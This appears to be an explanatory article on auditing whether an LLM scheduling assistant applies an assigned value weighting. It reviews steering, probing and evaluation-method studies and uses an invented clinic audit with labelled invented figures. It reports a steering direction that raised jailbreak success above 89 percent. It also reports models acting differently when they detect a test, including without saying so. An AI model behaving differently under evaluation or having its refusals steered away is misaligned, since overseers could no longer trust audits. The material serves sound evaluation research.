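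A model can express a value because its training instilled it or because a prompt assigned it. Han, Lim and colleagues (*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, 2026) tested whether models use the same internal directions in both cases. They gave models 26,334 questions from real conversations, once with no system prompt and once with a prompt such as "You value Stimulation" plus a definition. GPT-4o-mini sorted the responses by whether they expressed the value. For each of Schwartz's ten values, the researchers then computed one direction from the unprompted responses and another from the prompted ones.

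The two directions for the same value partly overlapped. To isolate what was specific to each, the researchers subtracted the overlap:

remainder of *p* = *p* − (*p*·*q* / *q*·*q*) × *q*

Here *p*·*q* is the same multiply-and-add calculation as before. If *p* is (4, 3) and *q* is (2, 0), the overlap is (4, 0) and the remainder is (0, 3). They then steered Qwen2.5-7B with the full directions and with the remainders, and measured how much more strongly the model expressed each value.

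| Direction added | Change on a questionnaire (6-point scale) | Change in free answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

These are averages over ten values and five languages, although the directions came from English text. Han and colleagues conclude that the prompted directions contain something extra that strengthens their steering. The questionnaire results support this, since with the overlap removed, the prompted direction kept 73 percent of its effect and the unprompted one kept 27 percent. In free answers, however, both kept about half.

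The unprompted remainder also produced more varied text. In its responses, 40 percent of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 20 percent for the prompted remainder. For achievement, common words were "provide" and "consider" with the unprompted remainder, and "achieve" and "excellence" with the prompted one. Some neurons showed a similar contrast. Those tied to the unprompted part of achievement responded to passages about personal projects and setbacks, even when the passages didn't mention achievement. Those tied to the prompted part of security responded more to words such as "warning" and "threat". An automated method produced these descriptions, so they are only a rough guide to what the neurons do.

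The researchers then subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one for each value. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.48 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), so prompting seems to add something that doesn't depend on the value. They averaged the differences and used the result to steer models as they responded to harmful requests, with a system prompt that encouraged compliance. On one set of requests, the attack success rate rose from 13.3 to 97.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27.0 to 89.0 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

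That result may simply mean that the direction weakens refusals, a possibility the researchers also raise. But steering also made models more often follow instructions about grammatical gender in translation, which suggests a broader effect on compliance. Steering hardly helped with strict formatting, which the models apparently couldn't do well anyway.

The study's evidence from inside the models partly supports the worry that an assigned weighting works through keyword matching. An instruction to value fairness may work partly by making the model more obedient and partly by making fairness words more likely. An assistant has to comply with its prompt to apply a 70:30 weighting, so the obedience isn't a fault here. The prompts also named a single value without numbers, so the study can't show whether a model would apply a set ratio between two values. The main analysis used models with 1.5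 to 8 billion parameters, with further checks on models of up to 32 billion, and larger models may work differently.

### Reading a priority before the answer

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, came closer to the clinic's situation by reversing a stated priority while keeping the request the same. In one request, a user wants to knock down a wasp nest above the front door that night. One system prompt put preventing harm first, and the other put a fully useful answer first. A judge model scored how far each response preserved each value, and was told to ignore caveats and stated intentions and consider only what the response provided.

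A trained readout used activations from just before the answer began to predict whether the response would violate the stated priority. It scored 0.79 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the words of the request and the priority scored 0.68 to 0.70. That classifier didn't use word order, so a better text model might have closed some of the gap.

Che and Wu also steered Qwen2.5-7B between pairs of values, and the judge scored the balance between each pair from −100 to 100. Reversing the steering moved the score by an average of 59.0 points with directions fitted to each pair and 3.2 points with random directions. Stronger steering made the text less coherent. The requests stated no priority between the values, so the experiment shows that the directions can change a trade-off, but it doesn't show that a priority in the prompt works through them. Che and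 Wu say that identifying the model's own mechanism would take further causal tests.

### Increasing a value from the inside

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of internal steering, whereas a dose-response test at the clinic would raise the assigned weight in the prompt step by step. They studied five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each foundation, they computed a difference-in-means direction from about 200 short scenarios, added it at seven strengths, some negative, and had the model fill in a moral questionnaire.

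In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the ratings rose almost linearly as the steering increased. The researchers picked the layer with the best dose-response for each combination, which makes a linear trend more likely, but such a regular pattern across 14 models is still good evidence that the directions affect the answers. Steering also changed answers to a separate questionnaire about Schwartz's values and to a question about political views.

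A straight line doesn't distinguish a weight change from a level shift, though, since a level shift that grows with the dose would also produce one. To tell them apart, the clinic would have to vary both the steering and the facts. Suppose steering toward fairness raises the log-odds of booking Ana by 0.8 whether she has waited 24 days or 18. Her lead over Ben, who has waited 12 days, is four fairness points in the first case and two in the second. The effect doesn't depend on her lead, so it is a level shift. If steering instead raises the log-odds by 0.8 at 24 days and 0.4 at 18, each fairness point counts for 0.2 more than before, which is a weight change.

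The fairness direction may also capture more than fairness. In 12 of the 14 models, Yu and colleagues found fairness closer to authority than to care, and in one Llama model it partly overlapped with ordinary social norms. An evaluator who steers the assistant toward fairness could therefore also make it give more weight to rules, including the order of the queue.

### Readable in one layer, changeable in another

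Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, found that steering did not work best in the layer where a probe read a value most accurately. They had models reason about moral questions in four written steps. At each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks, including duty, consequences and character. Probes then predicted this division from the activations at the end of the step.

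The best probes had 17 to 22 percent less error than a baseline that didn't use activations. They worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers estimated that steering would most reduce switching between frameworks at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen. This estimate is rough because they added one fixed direction to stored activations without running the models onward from the changed activations.

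They also steered the models during text generation, at the layers where the probes worked best. Before steering, both models were slightly more accurate when they kept to one framework than when they switched. Steering widened this gap from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen and reversed it in Llama, from 1.3 to −0.2. The steered models ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, so some of the change may not be due to steering.

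Another limitation is that the probes read activations after the model had written each step, and their labels came from that step's text. A probe could therefore succeed by picking up the step's vocabulary. To detect assigned values, the clinic should read activations before the assistant writes anything, as Che and Wu did.

### Predicting behaviour in new conflicts

An internal measure would be especially useful if it predicted untested decisions. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured each run's effect on 66 values in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflicted. An effect of 0.5 means that training closed half the remaining gap between the model's behavior and always following the value.

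They then tried to predict these effects from how similar the values were. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effects. The best measures based on activations reached 0.45, and the maximum possible for any similarity measure was about 0.89. Comparing the text of example responses scored between the two.

Internal measures predict behaviour in new conflicts only moderately well. With a correlation of 0.45, they can help an evaluator decide which side effects to test first, but they can't replace the tests. The near-zero result for descriptions matters to anyone who writes value prompts, because two values that sound related may have little effect on each other in a model.

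Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values. Models trained on sets with more similar activations kept to their values better after the researchers inserted a contrary message into the conversation (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between descriptions was not significantly related to how well the models kept to their values. The models learned all of these values through training, so the clinic can't assume that the same measures would predict the effects of a 70:30 prompt.

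### Information the model doesn't use

A successful probe shows that activations contain information, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing that later steps never access. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer 74 percent of the time on trials where the model had given the wrong one. The invented assistant's prompt states "fairness 70", so a probe might likewise read that number perfectly from the activations even if the assistant doesn't use it.

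Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap in a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split its activations into thousands of components and ranked these by how closely they matched a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 2 of the top 16 components were on both lists. Removing components that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing components that only the probe relied on flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The model still gave a valid "True" or "False" every time.

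Even the larger effect looks more like a general shift toward answering "false" than a change in how the model used the facts. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared components changed 86 answers from true to false and only 4 from false to true. An evaluator who counted only the total number of changed answers would miss this shift.

### Style and decision together

Steering can also change a model's decisions along with its wording, even when the direction seems to concern only wording. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, asked three small models whether actions were acceptable, phrasing the question in terms of either a social rule or the action's consequences. One direction tracked the phrasing and another tracked whether the right answer was "acceptable", and the two were almost unrelated. Yet steering Qwen2.5-7B along the phrasing direction raised the log-odds of "acceptable"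 by 2.2 on questions where that was the right answer. In a comparison at lower strength, random directions had less than half as much effect as the phrasing direction.

The phrasing direction may also have depended on familiar wording. On 32 newly written questions, the probe identified the phrasing 59 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a simple list of keywords.

Values can also be mixed up with each other. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found that Qwen2.5-7B rated grammatical sentences as less grammatical when they described wrongdoing. Suppressing a morality direction made the model's moral ratings less accurate, as expected, but made its ratings of grammar and object prices more accurate. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, did not change consistently.

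*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that the intended effects and side effects of steering generally grew together, and that none of the internal methods tested balanced them better than a prompt did. Steering therefore isn't a cleaner way to change a value than prompting. For an evaluator, internal steering is more useful as an experiment than for use in the clinic.

### Suppressing the value direction

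The clinic can test whether an internal direction carries the weighting or only the vocabulary by suppressing that direction and measuring how both change. No study described here has run this test on a numeric weighting, so what follows is a proposal.

The evaluator first needs a direction in the model's activations that represents the assigned weighting, not just the word "fairness". The prompts for 70:30 and 30:70 contain the same words, so the evaluator can run both on the same cases, record the activations just before the assistant answers, and subtract one average from the other. Each case should have the same correct booking under both prompts, because otherwise the direction might only represent the booking the assistant is about to make. The case of Carla and Dev is suitable because Dev should get the slot under either prompt. The evaluator should also include cases where the longer-waiting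 patient should get the slot under both prompts.

Next, the evaluator makes the two prompts look the same along that direction. If the direction has a length of 1, *a* is the activation's score along it and *m* is the average score over both prompts, then:

new activation = old activation − (*a* − *m*) × direction

The evaluator applies the suppression on fresh cases, including many like Ana and Ben's where the weights change the booking, and estimates the revealed weights again. In this invented example, before suppression, the revealed weight on fairness was 0.70 under one prompt and 0.30 under the other. Fairness was the main reason given in 80 percent of explanations under the first prompt and 20 percent under the second.

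| What the direction carries | Revealed weight after suppression (70:30 prompt, 30:70 prompt) | Explanations giving fairness as the main reason (70:30 prompt, 30:70 prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting only | 0.52, 0.48 | 78%, 22% |
| Vocabulary only | 0.69, 0.31 | 53%, 47% |
| Both | 0.53, 0.47 | 55%, 45% |
| Neither, or the model has another route | 0.70, 0.30 | 80%, 20% |

Different bookings need different explanations, so the evaluator should compare vocabulary only when the booking stayed the same. The evaluator should also check the regression's constant. If suppressing the direction changes the constant but not the weights, the direction shifted the overall level of the scores.

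Damage to the model could look like a successful result, so the evaluator should check that the combined effect of both values hasn't collapsed. Replies should still name one of the two patients, and the assistant should still be able to compare dates and add up minutes. The evaluator should also repeat the test with random directions and changes of the same size. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that removing a moral foundation's direction harmed text about that foundation most, but cautions that without such a control, we can't rule out that disturbing any stable direction might cause the same harm.

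If removing the direction changes nothing, the direction may still matter, because models can store the same information in several places. Shi found almost no selective effect from removing the phrasing and verdict directions, although adding them had clearly changed the answers. Cho and colleagues also got unreliable results from simple removal, so they reversed the direction instead. The clinic could do this by doubling the subtraction, which would give the 70:30 prompt roughly the internal score of the 30:70 prompt. If the direction carries the weighting, Ana's slot should then go to Ben.

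The evaluator can also add the direction under a 50:50 prompt. If this raises the revealed weight on fairness but suppressing the direction under the 70:30 prompt doesn't lower it, the direction can influence the weighting, but the assistant can also produce the 70:30 weighting without it. The assistant may be copying "70" into its reasoning trace and reading it from there. The evaluator can test this by repeating the suppression with written reasoning switched off.

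## Combining the tests in a worked audit

Suppose the invented clinic is choosing between two models, A and B, for its scheduling assistant. It has written 300 cases and run each one five times under every prompt. Every number in this audit is invented.

| Invented result | Model A | Model B | Target or baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right bookings at 70:30 | 84% | 84% | 100% |
| Revealed ratio with fairness at 30 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.43 |
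| Revealed ratio with fairness at 50 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Revealed ratio with fairness at 70 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| Keyword decoys that fool the model | 8% | 61% | 5% wrong without the word "fair" |
| Bookings that flip after a paraphrase | 6% | 21% | 4% between repeated runs |
| Bookings that follow an edited weighing step | 70% | 15% | 4% change after a placebo edit |

### Reading the results

The models are equal on the first line. The revealed ratio, estimated from the bookings, is the weight on fairness divided by the weight on efficiency. At 70:30, B is slightly closer to the target than A, so a clinic that tested only this instruction might have preferred B.

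The two models differ under the other two instructions. From the lowest fairness weight to the highest, three days of waiting should be worth 1.3, 3 and 7 filled minutes. Model A treats them as worth 1.5, 3.3 and 6 minutes, and model B as worth 5.7, 6 and 6.3. With fairness at 30, Ben should get the slot, but B's weights still favour Ana. Whatever the clinic writes, B seems to weigh fairness about twice as heavily as efficiency, which happens to be close to 70:30. If B's ratio is also near 2 under the prompt with no value, that would confirm that the instruction has almost no effect on it.

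The decoys give the word "fair" to the patient with the weaker claim. The word raises A's error rate by about 3 percentage points and B's by 56. B can still do well on ordinary cases if the patients who appeal to fairness are mostly the ones who have waited longest.

Paraphrasing adds 2 points to A's flip rate and 17 to B's. This excess is the average squared change in the chance of a booking, so A's 2 points could mean that one case in fifty flips outright or that the chance moves by 14 points in every case. The clinic should check which. For B, the equivalent change in every case would be 41 points.

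In the last test, the clinic swapped the weights in each model's reasoning trace. A's bookings usually followed the swap, so its written weighing affects its choices. B's bookings followed it only 15 percent of the time. B could be calculating silently from the weights in the prompt, but its flat ratios make that unlikely.

### Which tests to run first

The clinic could have rejected B much sooner by running the cheapest tests first:

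1. Run the cases with no value, at 70:30 and at 30:70. Software can score the bookings, so this costs only the runs.
2. Add more weightings and estimate the revealed ratio at each. The cases stay the same.
3. Add decoys, edited facts and paraphrases. People have to write and check these.
4. Edit the reasoning traces. This requires a model that can continue from an altered trace, and someone to sort the continuations.
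5. Test other tasks, such as cancellations, in a simulated calendar.
6. Look inside the model, if its parameters are available.

B fails at the first step because its bookings barely change when the weights are swapped. Later tests could help explain the failure but couldn't reverse it. If staff plan to supervise the assistant by reading its traces, the trace-editing test should come earlier.

### How many cases and how many repeats

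Five runs of 300 cases produce 1,500 bookings. Treating them as independent observations gives a 95 percent margin of error of 1.9 points around the 84 percent. That margin is too narrow, because we learn little about how the model handles other patients from repeating Ana's case.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions that someone could have asked. With *n* cases and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

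variance = (variance between cases + variance within a case / *K*) / *n*

For a single booking, the total variance is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134. Two runs of the same case disagree 4 percent of the time, so the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.02. The remaining 0.114 is variance between cases. The margin of error is therefore 3.9 points, about twice the naive figure.

Repeating each case more often would hardly help. Running each case 20 times instead of five would reduce the margin only to 3.8 points, while running 600 cases once each would reduce it to 2.9 points with far fewer bookings. Repeats help more when answers to the same case vary more between runs. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, repeats can remove up to two thirds of the variance, compared with at most 15 percent here. The clinic still needs at least two runs per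 case to measure the baseline flip rate.

Different versions of a case also belong in one group when the clinic calculates the standard error. If it writes ten paraphrases of Ana's case, it still has only one case. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller's standard error tripled when he grouped the questions by passage.

To compare two models, the clinic should give both the same cases and analyse the difference on each one. Miller's formula for the number of cases, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, is:

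*n* = 7.85 × (*ω*² + *σ*²A/*K* + *σ*²B/*K*) / *δ*²

*δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting, *ω*² is the variance between cases in the difference between the models, and *σ*²A and *σ*²B are the models' variances within a case. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 across cases, *ω*² is 0.114. Detecting a difference of 5 points then takes about 485 cases run once each, or 385 run five times each. With the clinic's 300 cases run five times each, the audit can detect a difference of about 5.7 points or more.

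The revealed ratio needs a margin of error too. The clinic can draw 300 cases at random from its own 300, allowing repeats and keeping all the runs of a case together, then fit the regression again. It does this a thousand times and reports the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the ratios. If the range for A at 70:30 is 1.7 to 2.4, it includes the target of 2.33, so the clinic can't conclude that A gives fairness too little weight. For B with fairness at 30, a range of 1.6 to 2.2 would be well above the target of 0.43.

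*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that resamples whole groups in this way for ordinary scores and corrects for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, an evaluator who makes enough comparisons will find some differences by chance. When Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after the correction. The usual formulas may also fail when there are few cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against them below a few hundred data points, and found that a Bayesian model that accounts for the groups is more reliable for clustered questions.

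### Responses without a booking

Some responses will not name a patient, so the clinic should sort every response before scoring any. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) did this with 11,528 responses from eight models. Questions that asked directly for an exchange rate between outcomes drew usable answers 71.9 percent of the time and refusals 8.6 percent of the time. A qualitative format drew usable answers 92.3 percent of the time, so the question's format accounted for some of the unusable answers.

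A model may engage with a dilemma without giving a usable answer. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one Gemini model discussed the dilemma but declined to put a number on it in 118 of its 121 flagged responses. Models may also have no clear preference. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal" or "depends" to questions about their preferences, these made up between 48.2 and 100 percent of answers, depending on the model. The clinic has to give the slot to someone, so forcing a choice is reasonable, but a forced choice near the tipping point may hide indifference.

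Dropping refusals can bias the revealed weight. If a model refuses mainly when Ben should win, the remaining bookings make it appear to weight fairness more heavily than it does. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, excludes refusals, counts them separately for each condition, and repeats the analysis with the most common answer in place of each refusal.

The clinic can also calculate the lowest and highest possible overall scores. If a model refuses 6 percent of cases and gets 84 percent of the others right, its overall score is 79 percent when every refusal counts as wrong and 85 percent when every refusal counts as right. The lower figure is the relevant one for everyday use, because a refusal leaves the slot empty.

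### Checking the judge

Software can read who got the slot, so the clinic doesn't need a judge model to score the bookings. It may want one to read the traces, for example to decide whether A openly rejected the edited weights in the 30 percent of trials where it didn't follow them.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a judge's result for its error rates:

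true share = (judged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real corrections that the judge labels as corrections, and specificity is the share of other continuations that it rejects. Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.7, and the judge labels 58 percent of the continuations as corrections. The false alarm rate is then 0.3, and the estimated true share of corrections is (0.58 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or about 47 percent. If the judge had labelled 30 percent as corrections, the estimate would be zero, because false alarms alone would produce that figure.

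People have to label some examples to estimate the two rates. In one scenario with a judge this accurate, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labelled examples to get an interval less than 10 points wide.

The clinic should label examples from both models, because a judge can be more accurate on one than on the other. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) describes a case where this difference reversed the result. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened the apparent gap to 33 points. Fiedler recommends weakening the claim when a judge is this poor, rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

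### From results to claims

For model A, the clinic could write: "In these booking cases, the assigned weights changed how much waiting time and filled minutes counted, by roughly the right amount. Keywords and rewording had small effects, and the bookings usually depended on the written weighing." The clinic hasn't tested cancellations, so it can't yet say anything about them.

For model B, it could write: "The bookings matched the 70:30 rule in 84 percent of these cases, but the weights hardly changed with the instruction, and appeals to fairness often decided the booking." Saying that B ignores the instruction would be too strong, because the word "fairness" in the instruction may have made B more responsive to such appeals.

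| Pattern of results | Permitted claim | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Many right bookings at 70:30, no other weighting tested | The bookings matched the rule this often in these cases | The model follows the instruction |
| Many right bookings, but flat revealed weights | The model's usual weights are close to 70:30 | The instruction works |
| The regression's constant changes, but the weights don't | The instruction tilts bookings toward whoever has waited longer | The model gives each day of waiting more weight |
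| The weights change as assigned, but decoys often succeed | The instruction changes the weights, and patients' wording also affects bookings | The model decides on the facts |
| Right weights, silent reasoning: the weights change as assigned, but edits to the trace have no effect | The instruction controls the bookings, but there is no evidence that the written reasoning does | The trace shows how the model decides |
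| Good reasoning, wrong weights: the trace compares the relevant facts and edits change the booking, but the revealed weights are off | The bookings depend on the written reasoning, which doesn't apply the assigned weights | The model follows the instruction, as its reasoning shows |
| Right weights in bookings, wrong weights in cancellations | The model follows the weights when it books | The model has adopted the clinic's priorities |
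| Right weights only when the prompt mentions a test | The model follows the weights when told of a test | The model will follow them in daily use |
| Every test passed | The instruction changes the weights roughly as assigned in the tasks and settings tested | The model values fairness |

When a model reasons well but uses the wrong weights, the error is easy to miss. The model might write a careful paragraph about Ana's wait and the doctor's idle minutes, then consistently act as if the clinic had asked for 55:45. Each trace would look sensible, so the error would show only in the revealed weight.

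### When the model recognises a test

All these claims assume that a model behaves the same way in the audit as it will in deployment. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows how easily this assumption can fail. Twenty models played a national leader and rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of low and high values for five factors, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims. Each model rated every scenario ten times with the extra opening sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it.

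That sentence lowered average support for war from 20.72 to 7.29. Every model's average fell, by between 5.41 and 26.77 points. The largest drop was in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which went from 26.83 to 0.06.

The cue also changed which facts mattered most. Chupilkin estimated the effect of each fact in standard deviations of a model's scores, to allow for the narrower range of scores under the cue.

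| Fact | Size of effect without the cue | Size of effect with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Probability of success had the largest effect in 17 models without the cue and in only 8 with it. Civilian victims had the largest effect in the other 12 models with the cue. This shift occurred mainly because probability of success and domestic support had smaller effects. The small rise in the effect of civilian victims could be due to chance.

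So the cue seems to have caused both a level shift and a weight change. Nine models switched from success to civilian victims as the most important fact, and none switched the other way. This is hard to explain by a floor effect alone. Many scores were close to zero under the cue, which leaves little room for effects to show, but if a model adds up the same considerations as before and only lowers the total, a floor can shrink the effects without reversing their order.

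It is less clear that the models were reacting to being tested. The sentence also mentions human values, so the models may have read it as an instruction to apply those values. Chupilkin notes that the experiment can't separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values". The clinic could separate these effects by comparing "This is a test of fairness" with "This is a test of the booking software".

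Models can often recognise a test without being told. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did best. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they act on that recognition.

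The effects on behaviour are mixed. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, sent harmful requests to 35 open models. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance by 4.8 points, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8. Since these opposite statements had similar effects, the models may have been reacting to the serious wording. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points.

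The clinic can't rule out the problem by searching traces for remarks about testing. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models they studied. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the signals barely correlated with what the models wrote. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in tests. Even with every detected mention of testing removed from the reasoning, their main model used the habit 7.0 percentage points more often in tests than in normal use, and a smaller model used it 65.3 points more often.

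A better check is to compare the weights revealed by an obvious test with those revealed by realistic work. The clinic could replay old appointment requests, with the names changed, inside its full system prompt. Suppose A's ratio at 70:30 is 2.0 in the audit but 1.4 in the replay. Its weight on fairness then falls from 0.67 to 0.58, below the 0.6 at which the choice between Ana and Ben flips, so A would favour Ana in the audit and Ben in the replay.

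### When the task around the choice changes

Weights can also differ between two realistic settings, even if the model doesn't suspect a test in either. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. The models compared countries, or outcomes such as saving a life and receiving money. They did this either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

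For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly changed the country choices in 37 percent of comparisons. Paraphrasing did so in 10 percent and changing the temperature in 5 percent. The models' overall ranking of the 50 outcomes stayed much the same across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed. For a typical pair, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

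A change that large would turn the clinic's ratio of 2.33 into 0.94, giving efficiency slightly more weight than fairness. But the factor of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five settings, and the typical factor between two settings was 1.55. The models also had no assigned weighting, and an explicit rule with definitions may be more stable than preferences that a model has to supply itself. Asking for a Reddit post may also change whose opinion the model tries to express, whereas the clinic's rule stays the same in every task.

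In the comparisons of outcomes, the setting with no stated task differed from the others more than any setting except Reddit, so it was not a neutral midpoint. The clinic should therefore treat a bare question such as "Who gets the slot, Ana or Ben?" as one more setting to test, alongside those the assistant will work in, such as answering a patient's email, filling a cancelled slot and drafting the doctor's schedule for the next day. It should estimate the ratio separately in each setting and report the range.
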